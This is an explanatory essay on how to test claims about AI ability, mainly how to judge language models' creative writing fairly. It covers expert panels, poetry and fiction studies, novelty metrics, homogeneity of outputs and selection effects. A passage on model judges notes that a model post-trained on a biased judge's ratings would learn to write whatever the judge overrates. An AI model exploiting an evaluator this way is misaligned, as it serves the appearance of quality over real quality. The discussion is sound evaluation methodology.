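The simplest way to prevent people from raising or lowering a standard after a test is to write it down beforehand. For example, the criteria for a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, were written before the 2025 contest. The AI had to reach a gold-medal score on that year's problems under the same time limits as the human competitors, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest's end. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check.

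Small differences in wording can change the answer. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* covered only models that the public could already use, so an experimental system like DeepMind's wouldn't count. Its author thought none of the public models had come close. Someone might still find instructions that got one of them to gold on the 2025 problems, but by then the solutions would be known, and the instructions might contain hints. So the author promised to admit the mistake, and to pay everyone who had bet on "yes" twice what they would have won, if the same instructions also got those models to gold, or nearly so, on the 2026 problems.

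This is a good example of how to doubt a result, because the author named a particular shortcut, described a test that would rule it out, and accepted a consequence for being wrong. Some standards don't allow for such a test. Aaronson mentions Roger Penrose's suggestion that people, unlike computers, can just see that the axioms of set theory are consistent. A machine can always say that it sees this too, and Aaronson doesn't know how anyone would score the answer.

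People can agree on who won a bet and still disagree about what the result shows. Davis could pay Aaronson the $100 and still believe that the winning system doesn't understand mathematics. To bet on that, both of them would have to write down in advance how likely a system without understanding would be to win gold. If Davis had written 5%, the result should have changed his mind a lot. If he had written 60%, he would have needed to describe how such a system could win, and someone could have tried to build one.

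No list of shortcuts drawn up in advance will be complete. Hofstadter didn't foresee Deep Blue, and the philosophers of 2004 didn't foresee a machine trained on billions of human sentences. An advance commitment should therefore allow for revision if someone later demonstrates a shortcut or finds a fault in the test, whether the model passed or failed. For example, the unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in the Tower of Hanoi dispute had to be dropped, even though this helped the models.

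## How can a model's creative writing be judged fairly?

Aaronson and Davis could settle their bet because the Mathematical Olympiad has official problems and a marking scheme. Short stories have no equivalent, so anyone testing a claim that a language model can write a good one, or that it can produce only clichés, has to rely on readers' opinions, and readers disagree. Published experiments have also produced conflicting results. In one, people rated a chatbot's poems above those of famous poets. In another, experts found that models' stories failed most of the tests that stories from The New Yorker passed.

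### What makes writing creative?

Most creativity researchers define creative work as both original and effective, which they call the standard definition. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, points out that both words are relative. An idea is original compared with what some person or group has already thought of, and it is effective for somebody's purposes. A crow named Betty once made a tool to get food, although she had never made one like it or seen another crow do so. The tool was new to her and it worked, so she was creative by her own standards. Critics who call Van Gogh creative are comparing his paintings with the history of art and what art experts now value.

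Boden adds in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that a creative idea must be surprising, and that it can surprise people in three ways. It may combine familiar ideas that people don't usually connect, as cartoonists did when they drew the newt-keeping politician Ken Livingstone as a newt. It may fit a familiar style, though nobody had noticed that the style allowed it. Or it may have been impossible until somebody changed the style. Boden thinks all professional artists explore a style, and that the deepest creativity involves changing one.

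She also distinguishes ideas that are new to a person from ideas that are new to history. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, she has had a creative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first. This distinction is hard to apply to a language model, whose training text almost certainly includes *Macbeth*. But readers can judge whether a poem is good before anyone knows where its ideas came from.

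Surprise seems easier to measure than quality, because a model assigns a probability to every token. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) gave models the beginnings of professional writers' stories. Each model wrote a continuation exactly as long as the writer's own, and the researchers used the model's probabilities to compare how surprising the two were. The writers' continuations were less predictable. Some gap is to be expected, since a model mostly picks tokens to which it assigns a high probability. A string of random words would be more surprising than either continuation, so this measure, like Cropley's formula, can't distinguish a brilliant sentence from a meaningless one.

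### How a panel of experts can replace an answer key

Literary quality can be tested even if it is a matter of taste, because a tester can measure how much knowledgeable readers agree instead of checking answers against a key. Suppose ten people who know a lot about fiction read the same 40 stories separately and largely agree about which are best. The obvious explanation is that the stories differ in ways that these readers have all learned to value. If the readers didn't agree at all, their ratings would be useless.

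In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned this idea into a procedure called the Consensual Assessment Technique. A tester would apply it to stories by people and models as follows.

1. Give every writer the same task, such as a picture to write a story about. The task has to be open enough to allow very different responses.
2. Recruit judges who know the field, such as published writers for fiction or poets for poetry.
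3. Remove the names, so that the judges don't know who or what wrote each piece, and put the pieces in a random order.
4. Ask the judges to look through all the pieces and then rate them alone. They compare the pieces with each other and use their own idea of creativity, without a definition from the tester.
5. Calculate how well the judges agree. If they agree well enough, average their ratings.

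Baer and McKool (2014), in *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity*, recommend this technique over the more popular paper tests. But Cseh and Jeffries, in *A scattered CAT*, note that several studies have found specific choices of procedure affect how reliable the ratings are.

Averaging helps much more than one might expect. We can think of each rating as having a part that reflects the standard the judges share and a part that is peculiar to one judge, who may dislike stories about dogs or have read this one late at night. Let r be the share of the variation in one judge's ratings that comes from the common part. If k judges work independently, averaging leaves the common part alone but divides the variation in the peculiar part by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

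r / (r + (1 − r)/k).

With r at 0.3, a single judge tells us little. Three judges have a reliability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.23), or 0.56, and ten have 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 0.81.

This works only for errors that the judges don't share. If judges discuss the stories first, the most confident one may influence the rest, so they have to work alone. And if every judge is prejudiced against rhyme, adding more judges won't remove the prejudice. A reliability of 0.81 means that another panel of the same kind would probably reach similar verdicts, but a different kind of panel might not.

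### Poems and casual readers

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT-3.5 write poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the living poet Dorothea Lasky. For each poet, they used the first five poems it produced and five of the poet's own less famous poems. According to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people then read ten poems each, five by one of the poets and five by the chatbot imitating that poet. They correctly guessed whether the poet or the chatbot had written a poem about 46% of the time.

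That is slightly worse than tossing a coin, and with more than 16,000 guesses, chance is an unlikely explanation. The participants must have noticed real differences between the poems and drawn the wrong conclusion. Hedrih (2025), in *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*, reports that the five poems least often judged to be human-written were all by people. The poem most often attributed to AI was T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript". One participant complained that it could not have come "from someone that has feelings".

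In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including rhythm, beauty and originality. Those who knew nothing about the authors gave the chatbot's poems higher ratings on average.

Davis, the computer scientist who had bet against Aaronson, went through the poems himself. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he says that the chatbot's fifty poems contain no original or interesting thought, metaphor or phrase, with one arguable exception. He also found a simple rule for telling them from the other poems. If we assume that ChatGPT wrote every Shakespearean sonnet, every poem that is a single couplet, and every poem in four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB, we will be right about 88% of the time. Davis devised this rule after seeing the poems, so it might do worse on a new set by ChatGPT. Still, he is right that the poems could be told apart, even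 though the participants didn't know what to look for.

About 90% of the participants in Porter and Machery's study read poetry a few times a year at most, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had been assigned. The more experienced readers were no better at guessing whether a person or an AI had written a poem, so an ordinary interest in poetry may not be enough to tell the difference.

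Davis agrees with Porter and Machery that people preferred the chatbot's poems because they were easier to understand. Most of the human poems were difficult, and someone reading ten poems in a row for an online study is unlikely to give a difficult one the time it needs. He suspects that Kipling or Dorothy Parker would have done better than Eliot. So the experiment shows that an old model could write verse that casual readers enjoy more than unfamiliar poems by demanding poets. That is a real ability, but it is more modest than being able to write as well as Whitman.

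### Stories and experts

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) set models a much harder test in *Art or Artifice?*. They took 12 stories from The New Yorker and had GPT-4 summarise each plot in a sentence. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 then each wrote a story from every summary. With the originals, this made 48 stories, averaging 1,400 words. Ten experts, including creative-writing teachers and literary agents, read them without knowing who had written them.

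The experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each story, such as whether the ending worked and whether it had a meaning beneath the surface. Eight other experts had helped devise the questions. The New Yorker stories passed 84.7% of these tests, compared with 30% for Claude, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5. One of the widest gaps was on meaning beneath the surface, where the published stories passed 88.9% of the time and the best model passed 11.1%.

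Three experts read each story, and their agreement was moderate. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 when judges agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree, averaged 0.41 across the 14 tests. The experts agreed better on the total number of tests a story passed, where the correlation was 0.69. This is to be expected, because errors on separate tests partly cancel out in the total.

The comparison was hard on the models in two ways. The New Yorker's editors choose from many stories, so its published fiction is far better than most writers' work. The researchers considered including amateurs but found it too difficult and expensive, so we don't know how many of the 14 tests an ordinary person's story would pass. The models also tended to write less than they were asked to, so the researchers had them expand their stories repeatedly, up to 20 times, to match the lengths. Even a person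 might well ruin a finished story's pacing by lengthening it that many times.

These models are now more than three years old. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool that its developers built with writers, lists familiar complaints about models' fiction, including clichés, a lack of subtext and moralising endings. It also says newer models seem to be getting better at creative writing.

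### Training a model on one author's books

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the most informative experiment so far, which used both kinds of judge. Its 28 writers, recruited from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. They received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

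For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on that author's complete works. They left out the passages the tasks were based on, so the model couldn't just reproduce them.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated people without special training judged the results. No writer judged their own work. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that was closer to its style. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

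| Judges and question | Model with instructions only | Model trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which can make the differences sound larger than percentages do. Their odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' verdict on style is the odds of choosing the AI passage (74 to 26) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (26 to 74). The percentages in the middle column come from reversing this calculation.

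The extra training reversed the experts' preferences, although their preference on quality was fairly weak. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could be from about 52% to 63%. The estimate also comes from only 30 AI passages, each of which the judges compared with three human ones.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report more extreme numbers for what appears to be the same group of writers. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before the extra training and AI writing in 62% of cases after it. Three experts judged each pair, and the difference may come from counting their majority vote, which will favour the more popular option more often than a single expert does.

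### Why do the results differ?

| Experiment | Human writers | Judges | Length | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porter and Machery | Famous poets | General readers | Short poems | AI |
| *Art or Artifice?* | New Yorker authors | Experts | About 1,400 words | People, by a wide margin |
| Imitation, instructions only | Graduate writers | Experts | Up to 450 words | People |
| Imitation, instructions only | Graduate writers | General readers | Up to 450 words | AI on quality, neither on style |
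| Imitation, after training | Graduate writers | Both | Up to 450 words | AI |

The verdict depends on both the judges and the model's training. In the imitation experiment, experts and general readers compared the same passages and reached opposite verdicts on quality. Further training of the model changed the experts' verdict, even though the human passages stayed the same.

The other differences are harder to separate. The New Yorker stories were longer than the imitations, but their writers were also more accomplished, and the competing models were older. To find out how much length matters, researchers would have to ask the same writers and models for both short and long pieces. Length probably makes some difference, because a 450-word passage needs a convincing voice but doesn't need a coherent plot or a character who changes. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that the models they tested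 couldn't write long narratives without help.

The imitation task also gave the models the content of each passage and a style to copy, so they didn't have to decide what was worth writing about. Aaronson makes a similar point about the Beatles. If an AI trained on their records produced 5,000 new songs as good as "Yesterday", most people would say it had matched only the band's technique, and would still want to know whether it could have decided to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it.

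But the human writers worked from the same instructions, so comparing them with the models is fair. The comparison supports the claim that a specially trained model can carry out a detailed literary brief at least as well as talented young writers. It doesn't show how well either would write without a brief.

### What happens when readers know that AI wrote it?

Porter and Machery told a third of the people in their second experiment that AI had written all the poems, and another third that people had. Both groups read a mixture of both. The readers who believed the poems were by AI gave lower ratings, whoever had written them. Anyone who compares labelled works is therefore partly measuring attitudes to AI.

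Pictures raise the same problem. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* reports that participants couldn't reliably tell AI images from human ones. When the researchers grouped the ratings by who had actually made each image, they found that participants had liked the AI images more.

Removing the label doesn't guarantee that a test is blind, because readers may still recognise AI writing by its style. In the imitation experiment, a commercial detection program identified 97% of the AI passages when the models had only received instructions, but just 3% after the extra training. Before that training, experts were much less likely to choose passages that the program rated as probably AI. They may have disliked the clichés, or recognised a chatbot's style and marked the passages down for that reason. The density of clichés accounted for only about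 16% of the link between detection and preference, which leaves both explanations possible.

A tester could use Porter and Machery's method and show experts the same AI passages, telling some experts that a person wrote them and others that a model did. If experts who believed a person had written a passage still preferred the human-written passage it was compared with, their preference would be due to the writing itself, not the AI label.

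Some people think it is reasonable to value a work less because a machine made it. Boden mentions the view that art is communication between human beings, so machines don't count. Aaronson says he has never wanted to frame an AI's poem or picture, because he could always generate a thousand others just as good. A reader who wants to know how someone lived with grief also has a good reason to care whether the author ever grieved. These are reasons to want a human author, but they don't make the sentences any worse, so a test of whether a model can write well should exclude them.

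### Whose taste should count?

Who should judge a model's writing depends on the claim being tested. If a greetings-card company wants to know whether a model can write verses that customers like, it should ask customers. Testing whether a model can write serious literary fiction requires judges who read a lot of it. A test of one claim doesn't establish the other, but newspapers confused the two when they reported that readers preferred ChatGPT to Shakespeare.

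One argument for relying on experts is that they agree with each other more than general readers do. In the imitation experiment, agreement (kappa) on the quality of the passages written from instructions alone was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. Psychologists have also found that novices judge poems and stories less consistently than experts.

A tester can make up for low agreement by using more judges. Kappa is roughly comparable to the reliability of a single judge, so we can use it to estimate the reliability of a panel's average. Three experts with a kappa of 0.41 give a reliability of about 0.68, and the 19 general readers who judged each passage give about 0.62. The two panels were almost equally reliable, so the general readers' preference for AI wasn't just noise. Experts and general readers seem to have wanted different things from the writing.

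A better argument for experts is that they can notice more. Someone who has read hundreds of stories will recognise an ending that other writers have used many times, while a newcomer may find it fresh. This matters a great deal for judging originality, which depends on what already exists. One of the chatbot's "Dickinson" poems opened with an entire stanza that Dickinson wrote, and a reader who didn't know the original could easily have given the chatbot credit for it.

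Experts can also share a blind spot. The 28 judges in the imitation experiment all came from American writing programmes, where they may have learned to admire the same things. Even serious students of literature can judge erratically when they don't know who wrote a text. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without naming the poets. Davis recounts that they praised some bombast by Alfred Noyes, and that one student said his only reaction to a sonnet by John Donne was disgust.

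Panels have the most difficulty judging work that changes the standard. Colin quotes Proust, who compared an original painter to an eye doctor whose treatment is unpleasant but makes the world look different, so that people afterwards see Renoirs in the street. Aaronson thinks the Beatles and Shakespeare also helped set the standards by which we now judge songs and plays. A panel seeing such work for the first time might give it low marks, whether a person or a model made it, so no blind rating can show that a model is incapable of this kind of originality. Tasks that reward imitation are especially unsuitable for detecting it, because a writer asked to imitate Margaret Atwood would lose marks for inventing a new style.

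Some experts lost confidence in their own judgement when they learned that they had chosen passages written by models. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed them afterwards and describe an identity crisis about what good writing is. That seems an overreaction, because the models were trained on the complete works of admired authors, and experts who admire those authors had good reason to like the passages.

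### Can models take creativity tests made for people?

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and psychologists have long used quicker tests. The best known are the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which measure divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different ideas. A typical task is to list unusual uses for an everyday object. Scorers rate how many ideas a person has (fluency), how many categories they cover (flexibility), how rare they are (originality) and how detailed they are (elaboration).

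A divergent-thinking test would be easy to give to a language model, but the score would be hard to interpret. Baer and McKool say that even for people, these tests have been shown to have little validity. Any value they have depends on a link between scoring well and being creative elsewhere. Someone who thinks of 40 uses for a brick in a few minutes may have an unusually flexible mind, but a model can easily list 400, many of which may come from published lists. The link may not hold for models, so researchers would need to check whether models with higher scores also write better stories.

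*Art or Artifice?* avoids part of this problem by applying Torrance's four categories to finished stories, but the questions had to change a great deal. In Torrance's tests, fluency is the number of ideas, while in Chakrabarty and colleagues' version it includes the story's pacing and whether its ending works. A model's fluency scores on the two tests therefore shouldn't be compared.

### Can a model replace the human judges?

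Developers would like a model to rate stories, since it could read thousands of them in the time an expert needs for one. The experiment with the New Yorker stories included an early attempt at this, in which three models answered the same 14 questions as the experts. The models' answers had almost no correlation with the experts'.

Newer judges have problems that are easier to miss. *CLIN* (2026) compared seven models' ratings of short Persian literary texts with people's ratings. No model was best at everything. On texts written by people, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human ratings for originality, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest for fluency and elaboration. Whether a person or a model had written the text made little difference when the models rated more narrowly defined qualities like these. It mattered more when they rated overall creativity or emotion, the qualities most people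 would want a judge to assess.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model used as a judge clearly favoured stories written by AI. The model and a group of people rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity, without any information about who wrote them. The model's ratings differed significantly from the people's on all 11. On some aspects it gave every AI story the same score, even though different models had written them, while its scores for human stories were lower and more varied.

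A judge can have this bias and still look accurate. Its ratings could correlate perfectly with experts' ratings among human stories and among AI stories, even if it added two points out of ten to every AI story. It could then rate a mediocre AI story above a good human one. Before using a model to compare people's writing with models' writing, a tester needs to check its ratings of both kinds of story against human ratings, comparing the average scores for each kind as well as the rankings.

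Averaging ten ratings from the same judge model won't remove the two-point bias, because averaging only cancels errors that vary between ratings. Using ten different models might not remove it either, if they all learned similar preferences from similar training. The bias would do more damage if a developer used the ratings in post-training, because the model being trained would learn to write whatever the judge overrates.

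## Is the work new, and how much of it is the model's own?

A story can do well in a blind rating and still disappoint a reader who learns where it came from, even though its sentences are no worse. Its best lines may appear in an old novel, just as one of ChatGPT's imitations of Dickinson contained a whole stanza of hers. That would be a reason to doubt that the model wrote anything new. Or a person may have picked the story from a hundred drafts and rewritten the ending, which would be a reason to doubt that the model did the creative part.

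### How much of the wording has appeared before?

To check a text for borrowing, researchers search a large collection of other text for the same sequences of words, or n-grams. Longer matches are stronger evidence of copying, because nearly every pair of words has appeared somewhere, while a sequence of 20 words rarely appears elsewhere unless someone copied it.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combined results for several minimum lengths of matching text into one score, the Creativity Index. Suppose someone has already published the first eight words of the invented sentence "The old man walked down to the sea with a borrowed piano", but no run of five or more words from it that includes any of the last four has ever appeared. With a minimum of five words, the first eight words match, so only the last four of the 12 are unique, or 33%. The same is true for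 minimums of six, seven and eight. From nine upwards nothing matches, so all 12 words are unique. Adding the shares for minimums from five to 12 gives 4 × 0.33 + 4 × 1, or about 5.3 out of a possible 8.

Lu and colleagues searched about 900 million web documents. They left out any that copied or quoted the human texts, because a famous novel would otherwise match itself and score zero. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. The gap was 31% for poems, 52% for novels and 115% for speeches. When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102.5%, so the models' wording was often a slight variation on something already on the web.

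A model can score high on originality by writing nonsense. In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore combined originality, measured as the share of unseen n-grams, with a quality rating from GPT-4o. They used the harmonic mean, 2oq/(o + q), where o is originality and q is quality, both between 0 and 1. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. They tested small models whose developers had published the training data, so they could search the text each model had learned from.

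The four base models scored lower on average than the reference texts that came with the tasks. The one model with post-training, OLMo-7B-Instruct, did better. The table shows its combined scores for sequences of five words.

| Task | Reference texts | OLMo-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing a children's story | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Solving a practical problem with everyday objects | 0.73 | 0.56 |

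Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that models write less novel text than people, but their evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories, so the first row doesn't compare a model with people. The reference lines of poetry came from poetry websites and Reddit, and the training data may have contained some of those lines, which would make the poets look unoriginal. On the practical problems, the model's wording was nearly as original as the reference solutions' (0.56 against 0.60), and the model scored lower on novelty because its solutions were worse.

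The two studies also have conflicting results on post-training. Lu and colleagues found that it lowered the Creativity Index by 30%, while Padmakumar and colleagues found that it made wording more original. This might be because Lu and colleagues searched the web, while Padmakumar and colleagues searched the models' own training data. But Padmakumar and colleagues compared only one pair of models, so their result may not generalize.

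These results do rule out the simplest version of the first doubt, that models only repeat passages they have stored. In OLMo-7B-Instruct's poetry, 87% of the six-word sequences appeared nowhere in its training data.

### Does new wording mean a new idea?

If someone writes that slumber mends the frayed cuff of worry, the words may match nothing on the web, but the idea is Shakespeare's. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses close paraphrases. Lu and colleagues catch some of these paraphrases by comparing the meanings of words, but a program that compares phrases still won't detect a borrowed plot.

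Unusual wording may also express no worthwhile idea. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers read short passages of fiction, some from The New Yorker and some by models, and rated thousands of individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if the writer found it original and thought it made sense both by itself and in the passage. GPT-5's description of someone praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs" did not meet this standard. Among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, about 91% of ratings were not "creative". Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to be rated creative, but creative ratings were uncommon overall.

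Some familiar wording counted as creative. The writers admired "Even when you're here, you're not here" for what it showed about a couple in the story, although it uses very common words in a common order. About a quarter of the creative expressions were worded more predictably than average.

Saakyan and colleagues also ran a small test of GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, with five passages from each. The odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for these models as for the human authors. With so few passages, the ratio is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. As in the experiments with whole stories, the human authors had been published in The New Yorker.

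Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who accepts that models produce new text but thinks they only interpolate. This sceptic expects models to handle cases that are similar enough to their training examples and to fail on the rest. Counting new n-grams (short word sequences) can't settle the question, because even a conventional sonnet contains many sequences that nobody has written before. A tester can alter a reasoning problem until memorised examples no longer help, but nobody has a good measure of how far a story is from earlier ones. Boden also counts unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one form of creativity, so showing that a story's parts are old doesn't show that the story is uncreative.

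### Would people pass the same test?

Lu and colleagues applied the Creativity Index to three groups of human authors. Classic literature scored 21.6% higher than popular young adult fiction and 13.8% higher than books published in 2023. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*.

The gap between these two novels is slightly larger than the gap between poets and models, but people don't conclude from it that Stephenie Meyer didn't write *Twilight* or that she took its plot from the web. A low score doesn't show that a person's book is derivative, so it can't show that a model's story is derivative either. To show that, a critic has to find the particular source.

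Lu and colleagues suggest that the classics score highly because of their complex themes and rich language, but some of the difference might come from their age. Dickens wrote in an English that few websites now use, so his ordinary sentences may score as original when compared with the modern web. Lu and colleagues also point out that the measure can't show that a writer copied a particular document, since many people may have used the same phrase.

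A model is trained on more text than a human author can read, and it can reproduce more of that text word for word, so a match with an earlier text is more suspicious when a model wrote the later one. This is a good reason to search a model's work for long copied passages, but not to define originality more strictly for models.

### Good stories that resemble each other

A model's story can be unlike anything on the web and still be almost the same as the next story the model writes, which judges won't notice if they read only one story at a time.

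In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings by 8.1% for novelty and 9% for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might want the story. People who had done worse on a short creativity test gained the most, while the ideas made little difference for those who had done best.

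The stories written with access to AI ideas also resembled each other more. Doshi and Hauser measured this by representing each story's content as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing it with the average of the others in its group. Access to a single idea raised the similarity by 0.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. This increase is larger than it seems, because the scores of the stories written without help spanned only about eight points.

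So the ideas helped each writer, but readers as a whole got a narrower selection of stories. We can't tell how much of this narrowing is peculiar to AI, because the experiment didn't include a group that got its ideas from one inventive friend. That group's stories would probably have become more alike too, although no single friend could advise as many people as a chatbot does.

### Do all models write the same thing?

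Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 100 requests that have many good answers, such as asking for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page, and had each model they tested answer each request 50 times. They used embeddings to score how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning practically identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

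Randomly paired answers are not a fair baseline for the score of 0.8, as the current version of the paper acknowledges. They scored only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes 0.8 look alarming, but most of the pairs were answers to different requests. An advertisement for a phone case has little in common with a metaphor about time, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, worked out a better baseline. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of pairs from one model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. So the models repeat themselves, but a large part of the measured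 similarity comes from answering the same question.

The metaphor about time was the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, which described two main clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each original answer compared time to, 90% mentioned a river and about 3% mentioned weaving, so the answers were more repetitive than two equal clusters would be. But time also drew some of the least varied answers among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models.

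Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so they might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey to find out, but dropped it because they suspected chatbots had written most of the responses.

Even if models turn out to be more repetitive than people, they might be able to write more varied work than they do by default. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking for originality, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

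A comparison with people also has to match the number of authors. Fifty stories by one model would probably be more alike than 50 stories by 50 people, but so would 50 stories by one person. A tester who wants to know whether a model is unusually repetitive could compare ten of its stories with ten by a single writer. Comparing the model with many writers is the right way to find out what happens to literature when everyone uses the same model.

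### The best of a hundred

The other doubt is that a person did the creative part. A person can do a great deal just by choosing.

Suppose a model writes 100 stories whose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Each story has about a 99.3% chance of being less than 2.46 standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all 100 are below that point is 0.993^100, or about 50%, so the best story has about a 50% chance of being above it. The table shows how far above the mean the best story is on average.

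| Stories written | Best story, in standard deviations above the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If a model's stories average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, someone who always publishes the best of 100 will publish stories that average 7.5. Only about one in 160 of the model's stories is that good. A blind panel will correctly give the chosen story a high rating, but that rating won't reliably predict the quality of the story the next user gets.

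The person choosing needs good taste for this to work, because picking at random gains nothing. In the last section, a single judge had a reliability of 0.3, so the judge's ratings correlate at about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3) with the standard the judges share. This judge's favourite of the 100 stories will be only 0.55 × 2.5, or about 1.4, standard deviations above average, which is worse than the best of ten.

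Picking the best of 100 stories also gains little if they are all about equally good, because the standard deviation of their quality is then small and the best story is hardly better than the first.

When a person picks the best of a model's stories, the model still wrote everything in it, so the story shows that the model can write that well at least occasionally. Whether this counts as an ability depends on how reliable we require it to be, as with the model that solved a problem in 5% of its attempts. A program could check that model's answers, but a person with taste has to choose the best story, so the claim should be about the model and that person together. Human writers also throw away most of their drafts, but they decide for themselves which to keep. A model that wrote 100 stories and picked the best one without help would deserve credit for both the writing and the choice.

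To interpret a story that someone presents as a model's work, readers need to know four things.

- **The prompt**, in full. "Write a story" leaves nearly everything to the model, whereas a page of plot and sample sentences does not.
- **The number of attempts**, including those under earlier versions of the prompt. A person who rewrites the prompt 20 times is also selecting.
- **Who chose, and how.** Publishing the first output, a random one or a favourite leads to very different averages.
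- **The edits.** The simplest way to disclose them is to publish the original output. Changing a few words can matter a great deal if one of them is the last word of a poem.

Porter and Machery met the second and third conditions by using the first five poems that ChatGPT produced for each poet. Doshi and Hauser also made it clear that GPT-4 wrote the ideas and people wrote the stories. Their results are evidence that GPT-4 can help people write, but not that it can write good stories itself.

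Even when a published story's history is unknown, a new experiment can separate the model's contribution from that of the person who chose the story. The same person could choose from another model's stories, and other stories could be picked at random from the first model's. If the stories are much worse only when picked at random, the quality came mostly from the person's taste. Similar questions arise when a model's proof was already in the mathematical literature, or when a mathematician guided the model towards it.

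### Can a machine originate anything?

Some people think a machine could never deserve credit for a new idea, whatever is disclosed about the work. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never finished, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

In the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game, Turing replied to Ada Lovelace that machines often surprised him, and that nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from seeds that teachers had planted. The point about surprise is weak, because dice surprise people too, and Turing expected critics to say that the creativity was in the person who felt surprised. His point about teachers is much stronger, because if learning from others prevents a machine from originating anything, it also prevents everyone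 who went to school from doing so.

Lovelace was describing a machine that followed instructions its programmers had written, and what she wrote doesn't fit a language model. The model's developers choose the training data and method, but nobody has written instructions for producing any particular poem. Everything in the poem may still come from the data and the training, but we can't conclude from that whether the poem resembles anything earlier.

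In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned Lovelace's objection into a test. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it produces something through a repeatable process rather than a hardware fault, and its makers cannot explain how it did so from its design, stored knowledge and basic functions.

Whether language models pass depends on what counts as an explanation. If the makers have to trace how the model arrived at a particular output, models pass often. Anthropic's researchers couldn't satisfactorily explain most of the Claude outputs they studied, so Claude would pass with many of them, including any that were dull or mistaken. No model can pass if the makers need only say that it learned from a large collection of text and predicts what comes next.

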